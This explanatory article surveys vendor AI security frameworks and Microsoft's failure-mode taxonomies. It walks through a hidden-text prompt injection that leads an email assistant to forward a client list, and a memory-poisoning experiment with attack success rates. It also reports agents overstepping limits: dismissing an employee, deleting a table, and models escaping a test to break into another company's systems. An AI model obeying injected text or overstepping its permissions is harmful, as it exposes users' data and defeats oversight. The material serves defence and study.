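# AI security frameworks published by vendors, and the Coalition for Secure AI

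## What a vendor's AI security framework is

A vendor's AI security framework is a guide to the threats against AI systems and the defences against them, published by a company that sells AI models, cloud computing, data platforms or security products. Microsoft published one of the earliest in 2019. Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), Databricks and Snowflake have since published their own. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, began in July 2024. The guides are voluntary and are mostly for people at companies that want to use AI and need to understand the risks.

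An insurance broker might buy access to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, and connect it to its staff's email. The model would summarise incoming messages, look things up in the client files and draft replies. After a few months, the broker might let it send routine replies by itself. The broker would need to know what could go wrong.

Suppose a stranger emails a company to ask for a quote. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added instructions telling any AI assistant that reads the message to find the latest client list and forward it to an outside address. The employee doesn't see the hidden text, but the assistant reads it, and if it follows the instructions, the client list leaves the company without anyone stealing a password.

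In security terms, the *threat* is the stranger, who has a motive and a way in, because anyone can email the broker. A *risk* is a way someone can attack an AI system or the system can fail. Here, it is the chance that the assistant obeys text it should only summarise. A *control* is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a risk. Requiring an employee to approve each outgoing message might prevent the theft, limiting the files the assistant can open would reduce it, and logging outgoing mail would let the broker detect it afterwards.

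Controls such as human approval can also fail. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, exploited ways round human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Sometimes the testers wore people down with requests.

A *threat model* is a structured account of what the broker wants to protect, from whom, and how they could attack. The broker wants to protect its client files and reputation. The attackers might be strangers, a dishonest employee or a supplier, and they could get in through a message, an attachment, an add-on or an employee's login. AWS, writing about threat modeling for such systems, points out that the language model is only one part of a larger workload, so the threat model should also include old threats like stolen credentials.

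The threat model also has to change when the assistant's powers do. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* describes a calendar assistant at four levels of freedom. At the first level, the assistant can only look up free times. At the second, it proposes a meeting and waits for a person's approval. At the third, it books the meeting without waiting for approval. At the fourth, it notices in a meeting summary that six people agreed to a session on Friday and books the slot although nobody asked it to. An AI system that takes actions through tools is an *agent*. The broker's assistant was an agent by the time it could send mail. Before that, the stranger's hidden order might have spoiled a summary or a draft.

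### The basic attacks

The stranger's trick is called *prompt injection*, text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is *indirect* when the attacker plants the text in something the model will read on another person's behalf, as in the broker's email. It is *direct* when the attacker types it in as a user. In an example from AWS, a user claims to be the chief executive and demands all credit card numbers. Both AWS's *Securing generative AI* and Google, in announcing its first framework, compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, whereas a language model takes in both as one run of text.

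An *adversarial example* is also a doctored input, but it is meant to make the model misclassify it. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites researchers who added noise to an X-ray image, which changed the model's classification from normal to abnormal. *Data poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker alters training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned the training data of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

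Other attackers want to get something out of the model. *Model extraction* is copying a model's behaviour by querying it. Researchers did this to a credit-risk model on the BigML service with 1,150 queries in less than ten minutes. Google calls this model reverse engineering. Microsoft calls it model stealing, which is easy to confuse with *theft of model weights*. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that define the model. An intruder who logs in with an engineer's password and downloads the weights gets the model itself, whereas extraction produces an imitation. *Membership inference* is working out whether a particular record was in the training data. For example, someone who queries a model trained on a clinic's files might learn that a neighbour was a patient there.

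In a *supply chain compromise*, an attacker reaches the victim through something the victim installs or connects. In 2019 the worry was tampered models, and Siva Kumar and colleagues mention 22 models in one public collection that had no checksum, a short code that lets users verify that nobody has altered a file. Because of agents, attackers had more to tamper with by 2026. Microsoft counts 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. Some were password stealers that posed as trading bots.

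Siva Kumar and colleagues also assessed whether each attack violates the traditional idea of authorised access. Seven of their eleven deliberate attacks do not. The stranger's email in the broker example fits that pattern, because an email address is meant to receive email, and a stronger password policy would not have stopped the message.

### Framework, taxonomy, standard and law

A *taxonomy* names things and sorts them into categories. Siva Kumar and colleagues, at Microsoft and at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote theirs to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, and chose not to prescribe technical defences. Anyone can write a taxonomy, and if nobody uses it, the only consequence is that people keep misunderstanding one another.

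A *framework* adds advice about what to do. A vendor writes its framework on its own authority and can change it at any time. The broker could ignore every framework without breaking a rule, unless it had promised a client in a contract to follow one, but it would still be exposed to the attacks.

*Technical standards* come from bodies with a formal procedure for agreeing on a text, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). When Google launched its framework, it said it would help develop ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems that auditors can certify companies against. Compliance is also normally voluntary, but a company that doesn't comply can't get the certificate, which a large client may require. If nobody sought certification, the standard would go unused, and no authority would enforce it.

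Legislatures write *laws*, and everyone within a law's scope must obey it or face regulators and courts. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Suppose the broker trains a model further on old client emails and a client then demands deletion. AWS warns in its *Securing generative AI* guide that the only fully effective remedy is to remove the data from the training set and train a new version of the model. The guide may help the broker anticipate the problem, but the GDPR creates the duty to the client.

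It is hard to tell from these documents' titles which kind they are. The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Microsoft's taxonomy for agents includes recommended controls, so it is a framework in the sense above, though Microsoft calls the 2026 version "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist".

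Vendors' advice can also end up in documents with more authority. Microsoft says that in 2020 it worked with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and 11 other organisations on a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which MITRE has since developed into the widely known ATLAS. When NIST asked industry in January 2026 how to secure agents, AWS replied that effective controls sit outside the agent, where nobody can bypass them by persuading the model, and recommended its own scoping matrix for deciding how strict the controls should be. So the threats a vendor chooses to cover in its guide can matter to people who never buy from that vendor.

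### The main publishers

Most of the guides were published after chatbots reached the public in late 2022. Microsoft's 2019 catalogue is the exception, and it has no entry for prompt injection. Google released its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) on 8 June 2023, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). AWS followed with a matrix for generative AI on 19 October, according to AWS News Feed's *Securing generative AI* (2023), an entry in an index of AWS announcements. Khawaja, Pamulapati and Albano wrote *Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) Version 1.1* (2024) for Databricks, whose main product is a platform for data and AI. Two of them worked in security and the third was a product marketing manager.

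Nearly all the vendors then revised their frameworks to cover AI agents. Microsoft published its first taxonomy for agents in April 2025. Google announced SAIF 2.0 on 6 October in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), and AWS released its matrix for agents on 21 November (AWS News Feed, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, 2025). Databricks issued an extension in March 2026, with 35 new risks according to *Agentic AI Security* (Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues, 2026). AWS published a broader framework on 15 May (AWS, *ICYMI*, 2026), and Microsoft released the second version of its taxonomy in June. Snowflake's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise Starts with the Data* is part of the same shift towards agents, though its date is uncertain.

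| Publisher | What it sells | First document | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud computing (Azure), office software, AI assistants, security products | *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, November 2019 | *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, April 2025; version 2.0, June 2026 |
| Google | AI models (Gemini), cloud computing, security services | Secure AI Framework, June 2023 | SAIF 2.0, October 2025 |
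| AWS | Cloud computing, access to its own and other companies' models | Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, October 2023 | AWS AI Security Framework, May 2026 |
| Databricks | A platform for data and AI | Databricks AI Security Framework, 2024 (version 1.1 in September) | Version 3.0, with the agent extension, March 2026 |
| Snowflake | A data platform | Uncertain | Data-Model-Agent security framework, date uncertain |
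| CoSAI | Nothing; member companies pay dues | Coalition formed July 2024 | Risk Map initiative, to which Google donated SAIF data in September 2025 |

### What a company sells and what it warns about

Of the basic attacks, prompt injection and bad plugins are the most urgent for the broker because they would affect it directly. Extraction and weight theft are mainly the model seller's problem, since the broker did not train the model and does not hold the weights. Poisoning is also mainly the seller's problem unless the broker trains the model further. Guides from a company that sells models, one that rents out computers and one that stores data could all be accurate and still give the broker different ideas of what to fix first and who should fix it.

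The remedies also differ in how closely they are tied to the vendor's products. In its May 2026 framework, AWS works through a single prompt injection in ten steps and names at least one of its own products at every step. Microsoft describes the remedies in its 2025 taxonomy as "technology agnostic".

Such differences may reflect what a company has seen as well as what it wants to sell. Google's *Why SAIF?* presents the framework as a public version of the one Google uses internally, and Microsoft's red team drew the 2025 taxonomy partly from attacks on Microsoft's own agents. A cloud provider that writes at length about cloud security may be advertising or writing about what it knows best, and readers often can't tell which from the text alone.

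A framework's emphasis shows in which threats it lists, who the attacker is (a stranger, the customer's own staff, perhaps the vendor), who is supposed to act, and which remedies it names. Does what a company sells affect which threats it describes, after accounting for what the company was in a position to know?

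## Intentional and unintentional failure in Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy

By 2019 researchers had written more than 200 papers in two years on how attackers can make machine learning systems fail, often using different names for the same thing. Microsoft said in its announcement of the taxonomy that this inconsistent vocabulary had made the papers less useful. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover of Microsoft wrote the taxonomy, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, in response, together with David O'Brien, Kendra Albert and Salomé Viljoen of Harvard.

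The taxonomy was intended for engineers, lawyers, policymakers and security incident responders, the people a company calls when somebody attacks its systems. It was revised from a 2018 version after a year of consulting teams across Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards bodies and governments about how people would use it. Microsoft later organised its guide for engineers, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, around the taxonomy.

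### The seventeen failures

The taxonomy divides failures by whether there is an attacker. An intentional failure is one "caused by an active adversary attempting to subvert the system to attain her goals". An unintentional failure happens because a machine learning system "produces an inherently unsafe outcome". The first definition describes a cause and the second a result, so they aren't opposites. An attack can also end in an unsafe outcome, and some failures have no attacker and do no harm.

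Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy lists 11 intentional failures and 6 unintentional ones. Several of the unintentional ones come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

| No. | Failure | What happens | What it compromises | Breaks an access rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perturbation | Attacker alters a query to get the answer she wants | Integrity | No |
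| 2 | Poisoning | Attacker contaminates the training data | Integrity | No |
| 3 | Model inversion | Attacker recovers private features through queries | Confidentiality | No |
| 4 | Membership inference | Attacker learns whether a record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
| 5 | Model stealing | Attacker rebuilds the model through queries | Confidentiality | No |
| 6 | Reprogramming | A crafted query makes the model do a different task | Integrity, availability | No |
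| 7 | Physical adversarial example | A real object, such as patterned sunglasses, misleads the model | Integrity | No |
| 8 | Malicious provider | Provider recovers the customer's training data | Confidentiality | Yes |
| 9 | Supply chain attack | Attacker tampers with a model that others download | Integrity | Yes |
| 10 | Backdoor | Whoever trains the model hides a trigger in it | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
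| 11 | Software dependencies | Attacker exploits an ordinary bug in supporting software | All three | Yes |
| 12 | Reward hacking | System earns its reward without doing what the designer wanted | Safety | – |
| 13 | Side effects | System disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | Safety | – |
| 14 | Distributional shift | System can't adapt to conditions unlike those in training | Safety | – |
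| 15 | Natural adversarial example | System misreads an unaltered input that a search for hard cases turned up | Safety | – |
| 16 | Common corruption | Fog, tilt, zoom or noise defeats the system | Safety | – |
| 17 | Incomplete testing | Developers don't test the system in realistic conditions | Safety | – |

### What the labels on an attack mean

Security engineers traditionally ask whether an attack harms confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and results are right) or availability (the system works when people need it). The taxonomy labels each attack with at least one of these properties, so a responder can group an unfamiliar attack with familiar ones.

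A label on the examples describes what the attacker knows. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has no direct access to the training data, doesn't know the algorithm, and can only send queries and read the answers. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the algorithm or can see the model's code. The remaining field records whether the attacker breaks a traditional technical rule about access, meaning who may use a system and for what.

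The warfarin example shows how much the knowledge label can matter. It comes from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which used a dataset of 5,700 patients. The attacker adds invented patients to the training data, and a program adjusts their details and doses so that a model trained on the mixture makes large errors. The taxonomy quotes a poisoning rate of 8%, which is the share of training records that the attacker writes. At 20%, the dose changed by about 139% for half of the patients, and the change reached 359% for a tenth.

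Siva Kumar and colleagues labelled this attack black-box, which doesn't seem to fit the experiment. The main attack assumed an attacker who knew the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters. The researchers who ran it also tested an attacker who had only substitute data. They called that version black-box, but the attacker still knew the learning algorithm. The label therefore makes the attack look easier than the experiment showed. However, an attacker may not need to poison 8% of the data. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested warfarin dosing again with 2% of records poisoned and still found an effect, though a defence called iTrim significantly reduced the number of patients whose doses the attack made unacceptable.

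The model-stealing example fits its labels better. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied the credit-risk model on BigML. The model was a decision tree, in which the answers to a series of questions about an applicant determine the branch followed and the prediction at its end. BigML returned a confidence score with each prediction, and the researchers used the scores to recognise which branch an invented applicant had followed. They worked out the questions by changing the applicants' details and watching for a new score. Their copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

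The attack took 631 seconds, slightly longer than the ten minutes stated in the taxonomy. At BigML's prices at the time, the 1,150 queries would have cost between about 12 cents and $5.75. The researchers had trained the target model in their own account, so no real lender lost a model.

### Attacks that break no access rule

A customer who steals a model this way needs no special privileges. She logs in with her own account and sends the same kind of queries as other customers. Siva Kumar and colleagues likewise say of most of the first seven attacks that, technologically, "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system". But in the remaining four, somebody tampers with a model or its code, exploits a software bug, or abuses a position of trust.

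The "No" entries assume that the attacker can supply her own input. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modeling, objected to this in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), using the taxonomy's example of noise added to an X-ray. In a clinic, the attacker would have to write the altered image back into the clinic's files, which takes special privileges, but a bank customer who photographs a doctored cheque in the bank's app needs none. The privileges needed for poisoning also vary. Microsoft's guide to ranking AI security incidents, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), describes an attacker who poisons a company's training data by first breaking into the website that supplies it. Shostack wanted a diagram showing the attacker's position, which would have settled whether special privileges were needed in most of these cases.

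The access field mattered to lawyers because the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1984, depends heavily on whether access is authorised. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined how two of its provisions applied to eight of the attacks. One prohibits getting information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Courts disagreed about what counted as "exceeding". On the narrow reading, a user had to get round a technical barrier to break the law, while on the broad reading, breaking the terms of service could be enough. The other provision prohibits intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending code or commands.

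| Attack | Taxonomy: breaks an access rule? | CFAA access, narrow reading | CFAA access, broad reading | CFAA damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | No | No | No | No |
| Inversion, membership inference, stealing | No | No | Possible | No |
| Poisoning | No | No | Possible | Yes |
| Reprogramming | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software dependencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

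The taxonomy's classifications match the narrow reading exactly. Siva Kumar and Albert worked on both papers, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The damage column shows that an attacker may commit a crime without breaking any access rule, as with poisoning.

In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who took money to search a police database. The ruling made the "No" entries more important. If a customer copies a company's model, the company may have a claim for breach of contract, but it has a weaker case that the customer hacked anything. Copyright may not help either. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues pointed out in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) that copyright protects the code as written, and a rebuilt model probably won't share that code.

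The same argument has returned with prompt injection attacks, such as the stranger's email to the insurance broker. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* finds a gap in the law, because on a strict reading of *Van Buren* the attack succeeds although nobody has exceeded authorised access. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) also calls it a stretch to treat bypassing a model's refusals with prompts as hacking. A Lawfare article argues instead that manipulating an AI system can be a computer crime. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still calls the CFAA's application to attacks on AI a significant open question.

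Many of the alarms incident responders use detect signs of a broken access rule, such as a run of failed logins or an account with privileges it shouldn't have. Someone stealing a model looks like a customer using the service heavily, so without the right logs, responders might not even know there had been an attack. In their 2018 paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues therefore called for machine learning systems to keep suitable logs and raise an alert when someone attacks the model itself. They also recommended that companies write a plan for responding to each attack and recovering from it.

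### The provider as attacker

In two of the entries, the attacker is the company that supplies the AI. In number 8, a customer trains a model on private data with a malicious provider's algorithm. A backdoor in the algorithm lets the provider later recover the data from the finished model. Researchers cited in the taxonomy reconstructed faces and text this way from the model alone.

In number 10, the customer outsources some or all of a model's training. The provider returns a model that performs well on ordinary inputs, including the customer's held-out test data, but fails when an input contains a secret trigger. In the experiment behind this entry, a classifier of US street signs mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign only when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. The customer would not find this in testing unless the tests happened to include that sticker.

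Both entries have a "Yes" in the access field because a trusted party misuses its access to cause harm. But Siva Kumar and colleagues add that the answer may depend on the contract, and write that for number 8 there "may or may not actually be an access or authorization problem". If the broker signed terms allowing its provider to keep and reuse client emails, the broker might have agreed to let the provider extract them from the model, though its clients would be no better off.

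The taxonomy is inconsistent in counting the provider who takes a customer's data as breaking an access rule, but not the customer who steals a model. Both have permission to use the system, and both use it against the other's interests, perhaps in breach of a contract. One could defend the distinction by saying that only the provider holds a position of trust, but then the field covers betrayal as well as access. The comment on number 11 adds to the inconsistency by also blaming a trusted party, although the example is an outsider who sends a corrupt image to exploit a software bug.

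Still, Microsoft was selling machine learning services in 2019 when it published a list in which a seller of such services could be the attacker. This is some evidence that vendors don't simply leave themselves out, though not strong evidence, because three of the five authors were at Harvard and academic researchers had already demonstrated both attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues dropped both entries from their 2020 legal analysis because they assumed the attacker was a user of the service.

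### Hard cases

Suppose a self-driving car goes through a junction because it has failed to recognise a stop sign. If somebody put stickers on the sign to fool cars, this is a physical adversarial example. If the wind blew the sign over, it is an unintentional failure, and the taxonomy uses this case as an example of incomplete testing. The example comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which argues that researchers have concentrated too much on subtle alterations. An attacker could just knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and would work every time.

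A sign on the ground looks much the same to the camera whether a vandal or the wind put it there. Either way, the carmaker needs to build a car that can safely handle a missing sign. If a teenager sprays paint on the sign for fun, without thinking about cars, the teenager has caused the failure deliberately in one sense, but wasn't "attempting to subvert the system", so the failure isn't intentional by the taxonomy's definition.

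The cause matters more after a crash. The police have someone to look for only if a person caused it. Marshall and colleagues' incident guide covers only intentional failures, so an engineer would have to report a crash caused by wind somewhere else. But the engineer may not know whether a person or the wind caused the crash, and the taxonomy is easiest to use once someone has worked that out. Shostack recalls that Microsoft had earlier listed telling malicious input from unexpected events as one of five engineering challenges.

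Even if the vandal who put stickers on a sign were found, it would be unclear whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applied. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought prosecutors could treat the stickers as code sent to damage a computer, in this case the car. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) casts more doubt on using the CFAA against such an attack. It says prosecutors would probably find other laws, such as those against wire fraud, easier to use when an attack causes financial loss.

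The taxonomy lists natural adversarial examples as unintentional failures, but they can also involve an active adversary with a goal. These examples are unaltered inputs that researchers find by searching for cases the model gets wrong. An attacker could search the same way, going through thousands of photographs until she finds one that a content filter misreads, and then upload it.

*Reward hacking* has no outside attacker. A designer might give a cleaning robot a point whenever its camera sees no dirt, and the robot might learn to cover the camera. Nobody wanted that result, so "unintentional" fairly describes the designer's position, but it describes the defence less well. The designer has to protect the scoring system against behaviour that training has shaped to exploit its weaknesses, much as she would protect it against a person. She might prevent the robot from tampering with the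 score and check the floor independently.

The distinction is harder to apply when such a system also affects outsiders. If the robot broke into a neighbour's computer to raise its score, the neighbour would see an attack, while the designer would see an unintentional failure. Lawyers at Ballard Spahr (2026) raised a similar problem for the CFAA after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

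Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it was posting racist messages. Tay used its conversations with users as training data, and the taxonomy treats the case as poisoning. So does Microsoft's *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions*, which also mentions that users exploited a "repeat after me" function. Any message that Tay merely repeated came from a bad feature and required no change to the model. The attack was poisoning in the taxonomy's sense if the conversations changed Tay's later replies.

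Microsoft at the time blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" but also admitted "a critical oversight". The people who set out to make Tay offensive were attackers, but a public chatbot that learned from strangers was likely to hear abuse even without a coordinated campaign. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked at what point innocuous inputs become malicious in a system meant to learn from whoever talks to it. Classifying Tay only as an attack makes it easier to overlook the decision to let it learn from strangers, which was the part Microsoft controlled.

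*Incomplete testing* doesn't fit the taxonomy's own definition of an unintentional failure, which is an unsafe outcome that the system produces. Incomplete testing is an omission by the developers. A car that nobody tested in fog may still drive well in fog. If it doesn't, the failure is common corruption, and nobody found it sooner because nobody tested for it. Poor testing can also leave a system open to an intentional attack, for instance if the carmaker never tests the car on signs with stickers on them.

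The entry is still useful as a reminder to engineers. But if a careless practice counts as a failure mode, others could qualify too, such as training on data without checking it for bias. Shostack was surprised to find so little about bias in the documents. He thought distributional shift might cover some bias, but not the bias a model learns from data that accurately represents an unfair world.

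## Microsoft's threat modeling guidance and its taxonomy for AI agents

Microsoft released its 2019 taxonomy with two documents that explain how to apply it. One is a guide to threat modeling for design reviews, in which engineers look for weaknesses in a product they are building. The other is a *bug bar*, a table engineers use to rate the severity of reported flaws. Both supplement the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's standard process for building secure software.

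Microsoft wrote the guide for security engineers, who know how attackers get into systems but may not know how a model learns, and for data scientists, who often have the opposite problem. The first half lists questions that both groups can discuss. The second half describes the attacks and possible remedies, mainly for the data scientists.

### The reviewer's questions

A threat model usually marks *trust boundaries*, the points where data from an untrusted source enters a part of the system that relies on it. In the guide, Microsoft tells engineers to distrust even their own training data, and to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and the company that supplied it. At the time, Microsoft considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there was no standard way to detect it and many teams trained on public data that nobody had checked.

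Suppose the insurance broker trains a model on old claims to flag suspicious new ones. A reviewer would ask how the team would detect tampering with the claims, whether customers can add to the training data, and whether the team could return to an earlier version of the model. The reviewer would also ask how the team would attack its own data sources if it wanted to harm a competitor.

Other questions are about people who use the finished model. One is whether the model returns raw confidence scores, which helped researchers copy the credit-risk model on BigML. Another is whether a customer could build a product on top of the model and use that product to hurt people. Microsoft calls this kind of access authenticated but "inappropriate" and admits that there is a grey area. In the 2019 taxonomy, these are the attacks that break no access rule.

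The guide sets no threshold for passing a review, so if a team admitted that it wouldn't notice poisoned data, the reviewer would still have to decide whether the product was safe enough to release. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) later introduced a framework for auditing and tracking the security of AI systems, and Microsoft (2026) announced that it was expanding the Security Development Lifecycle to cover AI.

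In newer advice, Microsoft still refers teams to the 2019 guide if they are building generative AI applications that handle sensitive data, although the guide has no entry for prompt injection. For agents with tools, the same advice recommends a list of threats from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security.

### Rating the severity of an attack

The 2019 guide rates the severity of most of the eleven attacks and compares each of these with a conventional attack. It rates poisoning that makes a model misclassify particular examples as Critical, and compares it to an attacker taking over a computer on the company's network. Poisoning that only makes the data worse is rated Important, one level lower.

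Microsoft's threat modeling guidance had no close match for the stranger's email to the broker. The nearest entry is probably reprogramming, for which Microsoft suggested disabling the offender's account, but the stranger doesn't have one.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a new bug bar for flaws in Microsoft's own products. It covered attacks that manipulate a model's answers, manipulate its training, or infer private information from it. Planting text in a prompt counted as a vulnerability only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour, and flaws that affected only the attacker were out of scope.

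Assume that the broker's assistant is a Microsoft product and that somebody reports the hidden-text attack. Under the table that Microsoft had online in June 2026, an engineer could rate it as follows:

1. The assistant obeyed text from an untrusted source over its own instructions, so the flaw is prompt injection.
2. The stranger obtained somebody else's data, so the flaw is serious enough for one of the top two ratings.
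3. If the assistant sent the client list without anyone clicking anything, the flaw is Critical. If an employee had to click to approve the message, it is Important.

The last step follows an older rule in Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, where a flaw that compromises a server can also drop from Critical to Important if the attack needs a user's help. But human approval often failed in the red team's tests, so requiring a click may protect the broker less than the lower rating implies. This may make little difference inside Microsoft, which says it always prioritises fixing both Important and Critical flaws. A smaller company that used the table but had time to fix only Critical flaws would be more exposed.

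The ratings themselves have changed since 2019:

| Attack | 2019 guide | Bug bar, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that steals another user's data | Not listed | Critical without a click, Important with one |
| Model stealing | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate | Critical if the model is confidential |
| Recovering training data | Important, or Critical if the data is sensitive or personal | Important if the data is confidential |
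| Membership inference | No rating, because Microsoft left it to its privacy staff | Moderate if the data is confidential |

In its bug bar, Microsoft now ranks stealing a confidential model above recovering confidential records about people, whereas in its 2019 guide it ranked the records higher. Commercial interest could explain the change, because by 2026 Microsoft was selling AI assistants and had more to lose from a stolen model. Security is another reason to rate model stealing highly, since a thief with a copy can search it for weaknesses and extract training data at leisure, but Microsoft had already pointed this out in 2019 and still rated it lower. The comparison isn't exact, because the guide is for teams designing a product and the bug bar is for judging reports about existing ones.

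### The 2025 taxonomy for agents

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that threat modeling developed around software with known code paths and predictable inputs. Many of those assumptions don't hold for agents. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues.

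Bryan and colleagues interviewed people outside Microsoft who build agents, and consulted Microsoft's research, security and responsible AI teams and the groups building its agents. They also attacked existing systems and reviewed code and threat models. They describe the work as a *failure mode and effects analysis*, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. Engineers often also score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, but Bryan and colleagues did not, so readers can't tell from the list which failures to deal with first.

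It's also unclear how many of the failures anyone had seen. Some came from the attacks on Microsoft's own agents, but a year later Microsoft called the first version "largely forward-looking". Bryan and colleagues say they considered both existing and future systems. They illustrate the failures with sample scenarios but don't say which are based on real cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes the failures in Microsoft's taxonomy as anticipated rather than observed.

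The taxonomy classifies its 27 failure modes in two ways. A *security* failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a *safety* failure typically harms users or society. *Novel* failures are unique to agents, and *existing* ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 6, such as an attacker adding a malicious agent to a group of agents | 4, such as an agent that favours some staff when it schedules meetings |
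| Existing | 10, such as indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and bypassing human approval | 7, such as false statements, bias and users' emotional attachment to an agent |

The 2019 taxonomy classified failures by whether there was an attacker, while the new one classifies them by the kind of harm that resulted. In one of its scenarios, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss the employee. Bryan and colleagues classify this as a security failure, although there was no attacker. In another, a user discussing one record in a database tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. They classify this as a safety failure, although losing a table is a loss of availability and so fits their definition of a security failure.

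A company with separate safety and security teams might therefore send these two cases to different people. Both teams would probably want the same control, which is to stop the agent from doing anything drastic without approval.

The other division, between novel and existing failures, is also hard to apply. Loss of organisational knowledge is classed as novel. In the scenario, a company hands its financial records to an agent, the agent's provider goes out of business, and nobody left at the company knows how to produce the accounts. The same thing could happen with an outside accountant. Existing failures are also not necessarily less serious than novel ones, since Bryan and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, which they class as existing, potentially the most significant failure for agents.

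The taxonomy also mentions that losing this knowledge could tie a customer to its vendor, a risk vendors have little commercial reason to advertise. However, none of its 27 entries describes the provider as an attacker, whereas two entries did in 2019.

### The memory-poisoning experiment

The paper includes one experiment with numerical results, on *memory poisoning*. An agent's memory is a store of notes that it keeps between tasks, and poisoning it means getting a malicious instruction into that store. If the broker's assistant saved the stranger's instruction as a note, it might follow the instruction weeks later, even if the email had been deleted.

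Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4o model and the open-source toolkits LangChain and LangGraph. The assistant could reply to a message, ignore it or notify its user, and it decided for itself what to remember. The first email it received contained an ordinary question and an instruction to forward certain future emails to an outside address. The researchers then tested it on 30 emails, 10 for each of the three responses. The 10 that called for a reply were about the company's internal code, the subject the attacker was targeting.

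The attack worked on 4 of those 10 emails. In the other 6, the assistant replied without checking its memory, so it never read the malicious note. Bryan and colleagues then told the assistant in its standing instructions to search its memory before replying to any email, and the success rate rose to more than 80%. A developer might make the same change just to get better replies. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

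The experiment shows that the attack is possible but gives only a rough idea of how often it would succeed. With 4 successes out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The revised instructions also told the assistant to check its memory "especially when dealing with our code infrastructure", which pointed it towards the subject of the attack. The researchers had also built the assistant for the test, using a model that is now old.

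Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside authentication before an agent can save a memory, and checking that a memory is relevant and accurate before the agent acts on it. They don't report testing either defence. An accuracy check might not catch this attack, because the poisoned note was an instruction, and an instruction isn't true or false. Authentication looks more promising, but if it requires the user to approve each memory, it would add to the requests that wear people down.

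### Version 2.0

In 2020, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog suggested naming and versioning threat models like Microsoft's so that people could discuss them more precisely. Microsoft released version 2.0 of its taxonomy for AI agents in June 2026 and gave four reasons for the update.

The first was the rapid spread of open-source frameworks for building agents. People created more than 2,100 agents with OpenClaw within 48 hours of its release in January 2026. A security audit soon after found 512 vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after a single click. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords or access keys.

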